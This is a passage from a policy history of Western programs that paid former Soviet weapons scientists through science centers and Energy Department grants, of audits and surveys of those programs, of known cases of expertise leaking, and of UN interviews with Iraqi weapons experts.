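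The centers generally divided part-time work among many people. The Moscow center's own totals for 1998 come to about 35 people per project, and in 2000 three-quarters of the senior scientists on American-funded projects worked 100 days or fewer. A scientist who worked 100 days earned $2,100 a year from the grant. If his institute kept paying him $1,200 a year, the typical salary in the mid-1990s, the grant nearly tripled his income. His gain may have been smaller, because directors could move a grant-holder's ordinary salary to colleagues without grants.

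The same pattern held on a larger scale at Arzamas-16. In the mid-1990s, about 50 projects there supported some 1,200 scientists for about half their time. The laboratory had around 20,000 employees, so the grants reached only about 6 percent of its staff, even though it received more of them than any other institute.

### Money, projects and people

The published totals count different things.

| Date | Center | Projects funded | Money for projects | People paid |
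|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1996 | Moscow | 236 | not given | more than 12,000, all grades |
| July 1998 | Moscow | 593 | nearly $175 million | about 21,000, all grades |
| Early 2001 | Moscow and Kyiv | not given | $328.5 million | about 21,000, senior scientists only |
| 2010 | Moscow | not given | $836 million | not given |

The number of people therefore grew between 1998 and 2001, since the later figure leaves out junior scientists and technicians. The Kyiv center accounted for $45.3 million of the 2001 total. By then, American government agencies had provided almost half the money for both centers, and the European Union nearly a third.

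By the end of 2000, the United States alone had paid about 9,700 senior scientists. GAO calculated that this was between 12 and 32 percent of all such scientists, depending on which estimate of their number is right. The State Department thought all donors together had reached about half, but it based this on anecdotal evidence.

American support continued through the following decade. The State Department program for weapons expertise, which included the centers, had $52 million to $56 million a year from 2007 to 2009, according to the White House page *Detailed Information on the Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise Assessment*. In 2004, the White House rated the program "moderately effective", with full marks for its purpose and 60 percent for its results.

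### The biological weapons scientists

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the world's largest program to make them. Much of it operated inside Biopreparat, nominally a civilian drug and biotechnology enterprise. A former deputy chief of Biopreparat who had moved to the United States estimated that the program had about 50 institutes and 60,000 employees by the late 1980s. A senior official at the Moscow center thought that about 5,000 of the program's senior scientists posed a serious risk, along with 10,000 others who had relevant skills. Both estimates come from GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000).

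Redirecting biological weapons scientists was harder than redirecting nuclear designers. A physicist who leaves warheads to study gas pipelines has clearly changed his work, but a microbiologist may study the same organism with the same equipment whether he is making a vaccine or a weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention provides for no inspections to establish which he is doing. A biological program also doesn't need anything as scarce as fissile material. Several institutes kept large collections of dangerous microbes, so a buyer could have looked for both the expertise and the organisms in the same place.

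The centers began mainly with nuclear scientists. In 1995, 63 percent of the experts on the Moscow center's projects had a nuclear weapons background and 7 percent a chemical or biological one. The National Research Council judged this out of proportion to the threat and recommended more grants to biological institutes. Its reviewers visited one at Obolensk, south of Moscow, where half the staff had left since 1990 and many buildings were half empty. Obolensk had five grants, worth just over $900,000, for work on vaccines, biological pesticides and cleaning up oil spills. Staff either did not know or would not say where their former colleagues had gone, but the reviewers had the impression that those who left had moved to the West or changed profession.

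From 1994 to 1999 the United States allocated about $20 million to research projects with former biological weapons scientists, through the Moscow center and other programs. The money paid more than 2,200 people, about 745 of them senior scientists, or roughly 15 percent of the estimated total in each group. American officials said Iran and other countries had tried harder to recruit from the institutes since 1997. The US government then planned to spend about $220 million from 2000 to 2004, half of it on redirecting scientists to peaceful work and the rest largely on security, dismantling facilities and joint research on dangerous microbes.

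GAO warned that the larger program could preserve institutes and skills that Russia might later use for weapons. The risk was greater than in the nuclear program because the civilian research used almost exactly the skills that a weapons program needs. American officials planned to place their own experts at the institutes, if Russia allowed it, but they could do nothing if a scientist later took what he had learned to a closed military laboratory.

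### Two favorable judgments

The National Research Council's committee visited 13 institutes and met about 100 scientists. It concluded that the Moscow center had met its main objective and that the United States should keep funding it until at least 2003, when American funding was due to end. The committee thought the research was good, and one scientist told it that the center, unlike many Russian institutions, was not corrupt. It was less impressed by the attempt to turn research into business, which had "only limited success". It was also less impressed by some Western partners, who had lent their names to projects and then visited perhaps once a year.

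The praise is less conclusive than it sounds because the center's main objective was to offer weapons scientists other work. It met that objective by giving out grants, whether or not they stopped anyone from selling weapons knowledge. The committee found no sign that anyone with crucial expertise had gone to a hostile state, but it did not give the center sole credit. It also mentioned Russian controls on movement and the scientists' wish to stay in their own country, and added that one or two people like the spy Klaus Fuchs could do great damage.

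The committee also had some ties to the center. The National Research Council is the operating arm of the US National Academies, and the center's first director, Glenn Schweitzer, had come from the National Academy of Sciences. Most of the scientists the committee interviewed held grants or hoped for them.

Victor Alessi had been the first American member of the center's board, and Ronald Lehman was its chairman when they wrote their article. They described the center as a safety valve that had helped prevent an outflow of weapons scientists, and noted that its 21,000 grant-holders outnumbered the combined scientific staff of Los Alamos and Livermore. But the number of people paid does not show how many would otherwise have left. They also argued for more funding, saying that the State Department asked Congress for too little.

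Their account is more useful for explaining why the center worked at all in Russia, which they had seen from the inside. They credited its low political profile and the rule that gave Russia an equal voice in most board decisions. They also thought it helped that the Russian public had hardly heard of the center, but this may also have meant that few people outside the institutes would object if the government decided to withdraw from it.

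### Russia's withdrawal

On August 11, 2010, President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree withdrawing Russia from the center. He gave no explanation, but according to Schweitzer (2012), government spokesmen had claimed since about 2006 that the redirection of underemployed weapons scientists was complete.

WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* lists the Russian arguments that most of the Soviet-era scientists had died or retired and that the state was spending more on science than in the 1990s. Officials and security agencies also disliked the center's tax-free status and feared that it exposed Russia to military and commercial espionage. The atomic energy ministry, which had coordinated Russia's part in the center and whose scientists had gained most from it, had become a state corporation, Rosatom. The Moscow Times (2011) described pride as another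 motive, since the Kremlin was ending foreign aid programs in general and no longer wanted other governments to treat it as a charity case.

Members of the Supreme Soviet had made much the same complaints about spying and tax privileges in 1993, when Russian institutes could not pay their staff and the government needed the money. By 2010 the government could do without it. The dispute about immunity and access, which Yeltsin had avoided by putting the agreement into effect provisionally, had never been resolved. The decree gave no reasons, but the timing suggests that this dispute mattered more once Russia needed the grants less.

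Russia took almost five years to leave the ISTC. Medvedev's order had envisaged six months, but Russia agreed to let projects that already had funding finish first, although Rosatom's export committee had to approve those whose contracts were still pending. In a diplomatic note of July 2011, Russia said it intended to end the provisional application of the agreement. Under the terms in ISTC's *Statement of the 53rd Governing Board*, Russia would send another written notice after the last projects ended and leave six months after that. The donors told Russia that they were willing to discuss a new framework for scientific cooperation, but wanted to settle the terms of its departure first.

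The Moscow office closed after July 15, 2015, and the center's secretariat moved to Astana, Kazakhstan, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. The records of its work in Russia went to Russian state archives. Kazakhstan had housed a branch office since the mid-1990s, and the United States had set aside $11 million for projects there by 1996. Armenia, Georgia and several other former Soviet states had also received grants, so the center still had scientists to support after it moved. But it had lost access to the country where most of the Soviet weapons experts had worked. The center in Kyiv was a separate organization that did not depend on Russia's membership.

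## Whether Soviet weapons expertise leaked, and whether the money mattered

The two science centers had been paying former Soviet weapons scientists for about twenty years when the Moscow center closed its Russian office in 2015. In that time, only a few cases became public of Soviet-trained experts helping, or trying to help, another state build weapons. The grants may be the reason, but many scientists might have refused such work without them, Russian security officers may have stopped others from leaving, and some may have sold their knowledge unnoticed.

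### The survey of 2003

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tried to find out whether Western grants changed what scientists were willing to do. Deborah Ball, an analyst at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist at the University of Wisconsin, surveyed 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes in 2003. The State Department, which managed the American share of the science centers, paid for the survey to evaluate its own grants.

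The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue* summarizes a December 2004 lecture in which Ball described the survey. Russia's atomic energy ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed the closed nuclear cities, including Arzamas-16, the main recipient of the Moscow center's grants. The respondents worked in other fields that could be useful for weapons. Only some had done weapons research, so the survey covered a broader group than "weapons scientists".

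The main question was whether the scientists would consider working in their own field in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The White House budget office's 2004 assessment of the State Department program, *Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise*, describes the job as lasting one year. The job could have involved weapons but did not have to.

About a fifth of the scientists (21 percent, according to the lecture) would consider such a job. Half of the sample had received a Western grant, 12 percent had applied without success and 38 percent had never applied. Among those with a grant, 12 percent would consider such a job, compared with 25 percent of everyone else. Older scientists, women and people living in or near Moscow were less likely to consider one, but experience of weapons research made no difference.

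The two groups were the same size, so their figures should average 18.5 percent, not 21. Missing answers or a statistical adjustment could explain the mismatch, which does not affect the argument much. The gap between the groups is probably too large to be due to chance. In a simple random sample of this size, a difference of 13 percentage points has a margin of error of about 6 points. The real margin is wider, because people at the same institute tend to think alike and there were only 20 institutes.

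In a February 2005 conference paper, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, Ball and Gerber concluded that the assistance programs worked and that it was too early to cut them. They also reported that grants from Russian sources did not make scientists less willing to go rogue.

### Intentions and selection

Scientists who would consider working abroad may never do so. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, estimated that about 60,000 former Soviet specialists had skills that might interest a hostile state. If a fifth of them would have considered a year in one of the four countries, that would be 12,000 people, far more than the known cases of weapons help involve. Schweitzer describes physicists in Moscow who were repairing video recorders to make a living and said they had still turned down approaches from the Middle East.

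Survey answers can also understate the risk. A scientist who was already talking to Iran had a strong reason to hide it. Grant recipients had a particular reason to give reassuring answers, because a government that funded their grants also funded the survey.

The harder problem is that the centers gave grants to teams with good proposals, and scientists who already knew Western colleagues were better placed to write them. Those scientists might have refused to work in North Korea even without a grant.

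Suppose grants have no effect, and 5 percent of scientists with Western contacts would consider such a job, compared with 35 percent of those without. If three-quarters of grant recipients have Western contacts, then 12.5 percent of recipients would consider the job. If a third of the other scientists have contacts, 25 percent of them would. These figures almost exactly match the survey's, although in this example the gap comes entirely from who was chosen for grants.

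The result for Russian grants counts partly against this explanation. Russian funders presumably also favored able and energetic scientists, so if ability alone explained the difference, Russian grants should also have gone with lower willingness. But Russian funders would not have selected scientists for their Western contacts, so those contacts could still explain the difference. Western grants may also have been larger, or may have offered something Russian money did not, such as a foreign colleague whose good opinion a scientist wanted to keep.

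A fairer test would have compared the recipients with the 70 or so scientists who had applied and failed, since both groups wanted Western money. Ball's lecture combined the rejected applicants with the scientists who had never applied and gave one figure for both. The survey is good evidence that grant recipients were less willing to go, but weaker evidence that the grants were the reason.

### The Energy Department's programs

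The US Energy Department ran two programs of its own alongside the science centers. Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which began in 1994, paired institutes in the former Soviet Union with American national laboratories and, if possible, with American companies that would turn the research into products. The Nuclear Cities Initiative, which began in 1998, tried to create civilian businesses in Russia's ten closed nuclear cities so that Russia could shrink its weapons complex. Both programs were supposed to go beyond temporary pay and create permanent jobs outside weapons work.

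GAO audited the first program in 1999 and found that only about 37 percent of the $63.5 million spent by mid-1998 had gone to the former Soviet institutes. The American laboratories had kept most of the rest. Congress then limited the laboratories to 35 percent of the program's funds.

The Nuclear Cities Initiative had the same trouble. The Department of Energy hoped to create 30,000 to 50,000 jobs within five to seven years for $550 million (Parrish and Robinson, 2000, *Efforts to Strengthen Export Controls and Combat Illicit Trafficking and Brain Drain*). Congress doubted this was feasible. For 2000 it granted $7.5 million of the $30 million requested and limited the program to three cities and two weapons assembly plants. A 2001 GAO audit found that about 70 percent of the first $16 million had been spent in the United States and that the projects employed about 370 people, mostly part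 time. The program ended in September 2006, when its agreement with Russia expired without being renewed.

The most detailed audit, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007), returned to the first program. Staff examined payment records for 97 projects, visited 22 institutes in Russia and Ukraine, and compared their findings with the department's claims.

| The department's claim | What GAO found |
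|---|---|
| The program had supported more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians | Of 6,453 people in the payment records, 3,472 (54 percent) had not claimed any weapons experience |
| It had helped create 2,790 long-term private jobs | 898 of the jobs were part time, and GAO could not confirm many of the others |
| 350 of the jobs came from making radioactive isotopes | The institute could account for no more than 160 people, most of them part time |
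| 510 of the jobs came from a project on reactor fuel | Another Energy Department contract had supported more than 400 of them, and no more than 12 people still worked on the project |

People who claimed no weapons experience received $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid on the 97 projects. The department's rules required at least 60 percent of each team to have Soviet-era weapons experience, but 58 of the 97 projects did not meet this requirement. About 970 of the people paid were born in 1970 or later, too young to have contributed much to Soviet weapons.

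The project files show how this could happen. One project listed 27 people in its proposal and eventually paid 152, and GAO found no sign that the department had checked the added people. An American laboratory official was confident that a project on microorganisms employed former biological weapons scientists. When GAO's staff visited in July 2007, the Russian project leader told them that neither he nor his institute had ever worked on biological weapons. The department canceled the project that month.

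The 54 percent figure is uncertain because participants declared their own backgrounds. Some may not have disclosed their weapons work, and others may have claimed experience they lacked in order to qualify. Officials at one American laboratory said the Russians on a project had instructions not to discuss their weapons work, although GAO noted that the project leader and others had been free to declare it on the payment forms. Russian officials would not supply résumés, so nobody outside Russia could check the declarations.

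The department agreed with eight of GAO's eleven recommendations. Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reports that the department accepted the recommendations for better evidence of scientists' backgrounds and better job counts, but refused to reassess whether the program was still necessary. It argued that internal reviews in 2004 and 2006 had already justified the program. GAO replied that those reviews covered several programs together and predated the end of the Nuclear Cities Initiative.

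The department also said that most participants did have weapons experience, that no rule barred counting part-time jobs, and that projects needed some younger scientists to succeed. It was right about the rule, but counting part-time jobs weakens the claim that the program moved people out of weapons work. A scientist with a part-time civilian job could remain at his old institute, and more than one institute told GAO that it still did some weapons work.

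The argument about young scientists matters more because it concerns the purpose of redirection. Officials at Livermore told GAO that the program should include scientists of any age, since older colleagues could pass weapons skills on to them. Tacit knowledge can spread this way. But staff at 10 of the 22 institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, so it also helped keep the institutes going. In 2000, GAO had raised a similar concern about the biological institutes.

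These audits counted who was paid and who had a job, but did not measure whether weapons knowledge had leaked. They show that the Energy Department paid many people who probably had no weapons secrets to sell, so each dollar prevented less leakage than the department's reports implied. The program may still have kept some scientists with real weapons skills from moving abroad.

The White House budget office's favorable 2004 rating covered only the State Department's program, and it did not settle whether expertise leaked either. The office credited the program with helping to keep weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union, but said the program needed to do more to show that participants remained in peaceful work. The office's evidence included the 602-scientist survey.

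### Known leaks and near misses

The public record contains cases of several kinds, and the evidence for some of them is thin.

| When | Who | Buyer or host | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Several dozen missile specialists, some with families | North Korea | Russian security officers stopped them at a Moscow airport |
| 1992 and 1993 | Igor Domaradskij, a biological weapons scientist | China, then the Russian republic of Kalmykia | He offered his services and reportedly got no answer |
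| About 1996 to 2002 | Vyacheslav Danilenko, an explosives specialist | Iran | He worked there for years, and his role became public in 2011 |
| Until July 1998 | Iranian students at a technical university in St. Petersburg | Iran | Russia closed the course |
| By July 1998 | Staff of two Russian air-defense missile firms | Iran | Their employers sent them on false papers |
| August 1998 | Ukrainian missile experts | North Korea | They reportedly helped with a missile launch |
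| By late 1998 | At least five biologists | Iran | They reportedly took jobs there |

Most of the specialists stopped in 1992 came from a design bureau in the Urals that built missiles for submarines. The security officers kept them in Russia. The Moscow center's grants cannot explain why they stayed, because it did not open until March 1994. The case supports the original fear, since engineers with families were ready to move to one of the world's poorest and most closed countries. It also shows that Russia could sometimes prevent such a move without foreign money.

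Domaradskij had been a leading scientist at the biological weapons institute in Obolensk. In his 1995 memoir, he wrote that he was desperate for work in March 1992 and offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow. In May 1993 he made a similar offer to Kirsan Ilyumzhin, the president of Kalmykia, a republic inside Russia. *Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article by the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that neither answered. This is the clearest case of a senior scientist trying to sell his expertise, and he failed because he found no buyer.

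Iran recruited more actively. Its representatives offered biological weapons scientists up to $5,000 a month, about fifty times what they earned at home. Most who received offers turned them down, but scientists told reporters that at least five colleagues had gone to Iran. Tucker also cites an Iranian opposition group's claim that Iran had recruited several Russians. The group had an interest in making the program look dangerous, so its claim deserves less weight than the scientists' accounts. *An Analysis of the Brain Drain Phenomenon* (Shalkovskyi 2002), a master's thesis based on published sources, concluded that chemical and biological experts had left Russia only "to a very limited degree", but that Iran and Syria had managed to hire some.

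Weapons expertise could also leak through teaching, without any scientist emigrating. Iranian students came to the Baltic State Technical University in St. Petersburg, and the United States complained repeatedly that they were learning missile technology. Russia's security service closed their course in July 1998. Parrish and Robinson, researchers at an American center for nonproliferation studies, call this "brain drain through training". They point out that a grant does little to prevent it, since a professor can hold a Western research contract while teaching foreign students. American programs had also paid little attention to technical universities, which had become one of the main sources of leaks. At least one of the Iranian physicists whom Israel killed in 2025 had earned his doctorate in Russia.

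Danilenko's case is the most serious one involving nuclear weapons. He worked for decades at Chelyabinsk-70, the second Russian nuclear weapons design laboratory, and specialized in using explosions to make tiny diamonds. He later went into the diamond business in Ukraine. In November 2011 the IAEA reported that an unnamed foreign expert had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, ostensibly to help make such diamonds. It said there were strong indications that he had helped Iran with explosives work relevant to a nuclear weapon, and that he had lectured on the physics of explosions. Reporters soon identified him as Danilenko.

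Danilenko told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that he was not a nuclear physicist or the founder of Iran's nuclear program, and that his work concerned diamonds. His account and the agency's may both be partly true, because the same knowledge of explosions applies to making diamonds and to nuclear weapons, and the people who attended his lectures could have used what they learned for either. It is not clear what he knew about their intentions.

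He was also hard for a redirection program to find, because he had left the weapons laboratory before the science centers existed and the centers found their applicants through institutes. Tucker and Schweitzer describe similar gaps and mention reports that Chinese institutions had recruited retired weapons specialists in the Urals. In 1993 Schweitzer came across a leaflet in which a Hong Kong company claimed to have files on hundreds of former Soviet weapons experts who were willing to work abroad. Six years later he still did not know whether anyone had hired them.

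### Other reasons for the small number of cases

Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), at the RAND Corporation, argue that various barriers and disincentives had kept the number of cases of leaked expertise low, and that it is a mistake to treat the problem as simple supply and demand between poor scientists and rich buyers.

Loyalty was probably one of them. Schweitzer, who had run the Moscow center, thought loyalty to Russia and to their institutes would keep most scientists still working at sensitive laboratories from responding to an unknown foreigner without official permission. Ball reported in her lecture that the scientists in the survey felt a strong moral responsibility for how others used their research, and that most of them favored controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. Their support for restricting their own colleagues is stronger evidence than their claim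 to feel responsible, because people tend to describe themselves as responsible.

A later paper on the same 602 people, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, found that this sense of responsibility was common but far from universal, and weaker among the young. The age difference may have limited the damage, because the older scientists had built the Soviet weapons. It also somewhat supports the Energy Department's argument for paying younger people, although most of them had less expertise to sell.

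Family and culture also kept people at home. Tucker thought few Russians wanted to leave relatives and friends for a foreign country, even for more money. They could also earn more than physics paid without emigrating, for example by trading in leather jackets. By Schweitzer's estimate, about a third of the 60,000 specialists had retired or gone into business by the late 1990s, another third still worked on weapons, and the last third were looking for civilian uses for their skills, largely with foreign grants.

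Russian controls on travel stopped the group bound for North Korea and later closed the St. Petersburg course. They worked less well when an employer wanted the business. The two air-defense firms gave their staff false papers, and Russia prosecuted nobody over the 1995 export of missile gyroscopes to Iraq. Schweitzer suspected that officials in Moscow might relax secrecy rules for enough money. He thought officially approved trips abroad were a more likely source of leaks than emigration.

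Demand for Soviet weapons scientists was weaker than Western governments feared in 1992, at least for nuclear experts. Most states seeking weapons already had scientists to lead their programs and wanted engineers and technicians to solve particular problems. Iraq, the buyer that most worried Western governments, was under sanctions throughout the 1990s and under international inspection until 1998. Biological weapons were an exception, since Iran clearly wanted to hire experts but found only a few. Weak demand also cannot explain why the scientists who were offered fifty times their salary turned it down.

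The Russian economy also recovered. The State Department told the White House budget office in 2004 that improved circumstances had made scientists less inclined to work in a hostile state. By 2007, staff at 14 of the 22 institutes GAO visited said salaries arrived regularly and there was little danger of scientists moving to countries of concern. But the recovery began only after the 1998 financial crisis, so it cannot explain why so few people left during the worst years.

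Finally, many leaks may remain unknown. The public learned of Danilenko's work in Iran some fifteen years after it began, and only because the IAEA was investigating the country. Tucker worried that scientists could advise foreign programs by e-mail or sell copies of documents. About 300 biological weapons scientists from Biopreparat had moved abroad, and nobody knew how many had gone to countries trying to build such weapons. In 1996 more than 4,000 Russian researchers were working abroad on contracts of over three months, and Schweitzer thought several hundred of them were probably in countries that worried the West. Most of that work may have been harmless.

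### How much the grants could have prevented

The small number of known cases doesn't show whether the grants worked, because we would also expect few if the risk was always low or if most leaks stayed hidden. But we can use the survey to estimate roughly how much the grants could have reduced leaks, if we accept its result completely and assume that leaks rise and fall with the number of people willing to go.

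Suppose 25 percent of scientists without a grant would consider working for a hostile state, and 12 percent of those with one. If the centers reached half of the weapons scientists, as the State Department believed, then 18.5 percent overall would consider it, instead of 25 percent without any grants. The grants would have cut the number of willing people, and therefore of leaks, by about a quarter. If grants reached only 12 percent of senior scientists, GAO's lowest estimate for American funding alone, the cut would be about 6 percent.

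On these assumptions, if seven leaks happened with the grants, between seven and ten would have happened without them. Something other than the grants must therefore explain most of why there were so few leaks, unless the survey greatly understates a grant's effect.

The grants may have done more than the calculation suggests. The centers tried to reach the people who posed the greatest risk, and a grant to one of them could have prevented more than a grant to an average physicist. Parrish and Robinson thought that the Moscow center had changed the atmosphere among weapons scientists by offering them a realistic way into civilian work, which could have influenced people who hoped for a grant but never received one. But if Western contacts account for part of the difference between the two groups in the survey, the grants did less than the calculation suggests.

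A reduction of a quarter could still be worth the money. The two centers had committed about $260 million to projects by the end of 1999, and one expert who solved a crucial problem for a hostile program could do damage on a much larger scale. The grants could therefore be justified even without the mass departure that newspapers predicted in 1992.

Better evidence was possible. By October 1999 the Moscow center had received 1,920 proposals and funded 835, so it had the names of many scientists who had applied for grants without getting them. Tracking the funded and unfunded scientists for ten years, including their travel and employers, would have given a much better comparison than asking about their intentions, though Russia might not have allowed it. In 2005 the budget office's *Nonproliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Expertise* recommended that the State Department review whether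 long-term tracking was feasible. The progress note beside that recommendation describes a meeting to plan financial audits.

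## Iraq's weapons experts: lists, interviews, detention and jobs

The science centers in Moscow and Kyiv paid weapons scientists but did not track them for long afterwards. In Iraq, outsiders tried to keep track of weapons experts from 1991 until after the American invasion of 2003. UN inspectors listed and interviewed them. American forces later detained some, and the State Department offered others civilian work.

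### People as evidence

On April 3, 1991, soon after Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected the chemical, biological and missile programs, and the IAEA inspected the nuclear one. In an exchange of letters that May, Iraq agreed that inspectors could arrive anywhere without notice, copy records and interview people.

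The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) replaced UNSCOM in 1999. According to its *Summary of the compendium of Iraq’s proscribed weapons programmes* (2006), more than 2,000 managers, scientists, engineers and technicians had worked directly on the chemical, biological and missile programs. Inspectors learned most of their names from interviews and from records that Iraq handed over or that they found themselves. About 100 of these people ran the military industries by 1991. Many had trained abroad at the state's expense.

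The experts mattered because Iraq had secretly destroyed missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and many of the documents about them. Inspectors could count the weapons that Iraq declared, but often only the people who had destroyed the rest could say how many there had been and where the remains were.

Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate largely controlled which weapons experts the inspectors met, and it often claimed that an expert was dead or out of the country. Inspectors could question the foreign consultants who had helped Iraq only if the consultants' own governments cooperated.

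Iraq complained that a few governments dominated UNSCOM and that its inspectors cared more about collecting intelligence, perhaps for hostile purposes, than about disarmament. A list of weapons experts could be used for such purposes, and the killing of Yahya El-Mashad in Paris in 1980 had shown that people who worked for Iraq could be targets.

UNMOVIC's own account gives this complaint some support. In 1998, more than 40 of UNSCOM's roughly 60 headquarters staff were on loan from governments, and it was sometimes hard to show that they answered only to the UN. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* adds that some documents were lost, misplaced or stolen. The inspectors also chose encryption to keep Iraq from reading their messages, knowing that the countries with the best code-breakers probably could. Anyone named in UNSCOM's files relied on its staff to keep that information confidential.

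### Hussein Kamel's defection

The most important source, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, came forward without an interview request. He had run the ministry in charge of Iraq's weapons programs and fled to Jordan in August 1995. Major revelations about the nuclear program followed, according to ExportControls.info, and Iraq admitted that it had been hiding parts of its other programs too.

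The inspectors then relied more on investigation, interviewing more scientists and officials, searching for documents and examining computers. They also wrote specific procedures for interviews. They became much more suspicious, and after 1995 they increasingly expected Iraq to prove that it had no weapons left. UNMOVIC later called this "very difficult" and in many cases a "mission impossible".

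Kamel returned to Iraq in February 1996, and relatives acting with the regime's approval killed him within days. Any Iraqi scientist thinking of speaking freely would have known about it.

### Private interviews under Resolution 1441

The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return for almost four years. On November 8, 2002, with the United States threatening war, the Security Council passed Resolution 1441. It gave inspectors the right to interview anyone in private, wherever they chose, inside or outside Iraq. They could also take a scientist's family out of the country with him.

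The IAEA held the first interview that December, with an expert at Baghdad Technical University. Its inspectors picked a private office at random and used no cameras or recorders, but the scientist asked for an Iraqi witness (UN News, *UN resumes interviews of scientists on Iraqi arms programme*, 2002). UNMOVIC had asked 16 people for private interviews by January 28, 2003, but had held none, according to IAEA (2003). Some came but insisted on a witness.

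The number of people who accepted UNMOVIC's terms rose late.

| By (2003) | People asked | People who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| January 28 | 16 | 0 |
| February 28 | 28 | 3 |
| March 7 | 38 | 10 |
| March 18, when inspectors left | 54 | 14 |

The final figures come from the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Eleven of the 14 interviews took place in the last three weeks, when war was close.

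The Iraqi government said the scientists themselves were refusing to be interviewed alone. An Iraqi official said they feared inspectors would distort their words, according to IslamWeb's *Iraqi Scientists Refuse Solo Questioning*. Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, suggested that they wanted a witness who could confirm they had said nothing the authorities disliked. The timing of the interviews supports Blix, because purely personal decisions would not have followed diplomatic events so closely. In January, Iraqi officials promised to "encourage" people to speak alone. The first three to do so, who had all declined before, changed their minds just before Blix's next visit to Baghdad, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003).

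Scientists had good reason to fear their government. Hussein Shahristani, a nuclear scientist, refused an order to work on a weapon in the late 1970s. The regime tortured him and imprisoned him for 11 years, Hunter and Salama recount in *Iraq's WMD Scientists in the Crossfire*. A tape recorder therefore offered some protection, but the inspectors would not accept one because they thought recordings and official observers kept scientists from talking openly.

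On February 6 a biological weapons scientist became the first to speak to the inspectors without an official present, but his government still knew who had talked and when. Dawn's *Scientist accepts private interview* (2003) reports that a source in the Iraqi agency that dealt with the inspectors gave reporters the scientist's name that day.

Interviews abroad might have solved this problem, and UNMOVIC planned to hold some in Cyprus. But the resolution gave no rules for getting families out or handling asylum requests, and Cyprus refused to grant asylum, according to Time's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad*. A scientist who went there might have had to return to Baghdad, and the regime could have punished any relatives left behind. The inspectors left Iraq before taking anyone abroad.

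### What the inspectors learned

The IAEA had an easier task, because it already knew the nuclear program well and Iraq gave it a better list. The list had the names and current workplaces of 430 key technical staff, including most of the essential people. The agency interviewed 17 of them at places it chose. At first they refused to speak without an Iraqi observer. Later they agreed to come alone but asked to be taped, and only two spoke without a recorder. In a report quoted by the British Iraq Inquiry, the agency still said that most of the interviews had significantly helped it understand Iraq's nuclear capabilities. Taped testimony could therefore be useful when the questioner had other evidence to check it against.

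UNMOVIC found it harder just to get the names. In December 2002 it asked Iraq for everyone who had worked on the banned programs. Iraq's reply left out people it had named in its own earlier declarations. Iraq eventually supplied 31 lists, five of which named people who had handled or destroyed banned materials. UNMOVIC needed these people most, because Iraq claimed to have no documents proving the destruction.

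The most important example was anthrax, which Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991. In early 2003 Iraqi workers dug up remains of bombs built to carry biological agents at a site where Iraq said it had destroyed 157 of them. Together with earlier excavations, this accounted for 128 bombs, and the liquid in two of them tested positive for anthrax. This evidence supported part of Iraq's story, but it couldn't show how much anthrax Iraq had made or whether some had gone elsewhere. The people who had destroyed it might have known. UNMOVIC received their names but had to leave Iraq before it could interview them.

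UNMOVIC did find one clear violation, the Al Samoud 2 missile, which could exceed the 150-kilometer limit. Iraq had declared the missile and its test results, a panel of foreign experts assessed the data, and the interviews played no obvious part in the finding.

### The denials were mostly true

In June 2003 Blix told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its banned programs. UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003) reports that he said a long list of items was still unaccounted for, but that "it is not justified to jump to the conclusion that something exists" for that reason. Anthrax was the only item he came close to saying Iraq still had, but he decided that the evidence was not compelling, according to remarks that the Arms Control Association published.

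The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, had far more freedom and time than the UN inspectors. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and it saw no credible sign that production resumed. The scientists who had told the UN that there were no stockpiles were broadly telling the truth. Their word had carried little weight because Iraq had lied to inspectors for years and a scientist protecting a secret program would have said the same thing.

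An invented example shows why the conditions of an interview mattered. An inspector thinks there is an even chance that Iraq has a secret program. If there is none, every scientist will deny it. If there is one and an official is sitting in the room, 95 percent of those who know about it will also deny it. Five denials, treated as independent, then lower the inspector's estimate only from 50 percent to 44 percent. If the same five people were safe abroad with their families, and only half of those who knew would still lie, their denials would lower the estimate to 3 percent. Real scientists from one country share fears and loyalties, so their answers are not independent, and even interviews in Cyprus would have been weaker evidence than this example suggests. But the Security Council could have learned much more from them than it did from interviews in Baghdad.

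### Detention and questioning after the invasion

American officials continued to question scientists after Baghdad fell in April 2003. By July, officials working under the CIA's direction had interviewed four senior scientists and more than a dozen junior ones. The Americans had arrested some scientists and held them for months, and had made deals with others in return for information. All of those interviewed denied that Saddam Hussein had revived his nuclear program, according to *Iraqi Scientists Deny Arms Efforts* (2003), which relays a Washington Post report. Before the war, the usual explanation was that fear of Saddam kept scientists silent, but this was less plausible once he had lost power.

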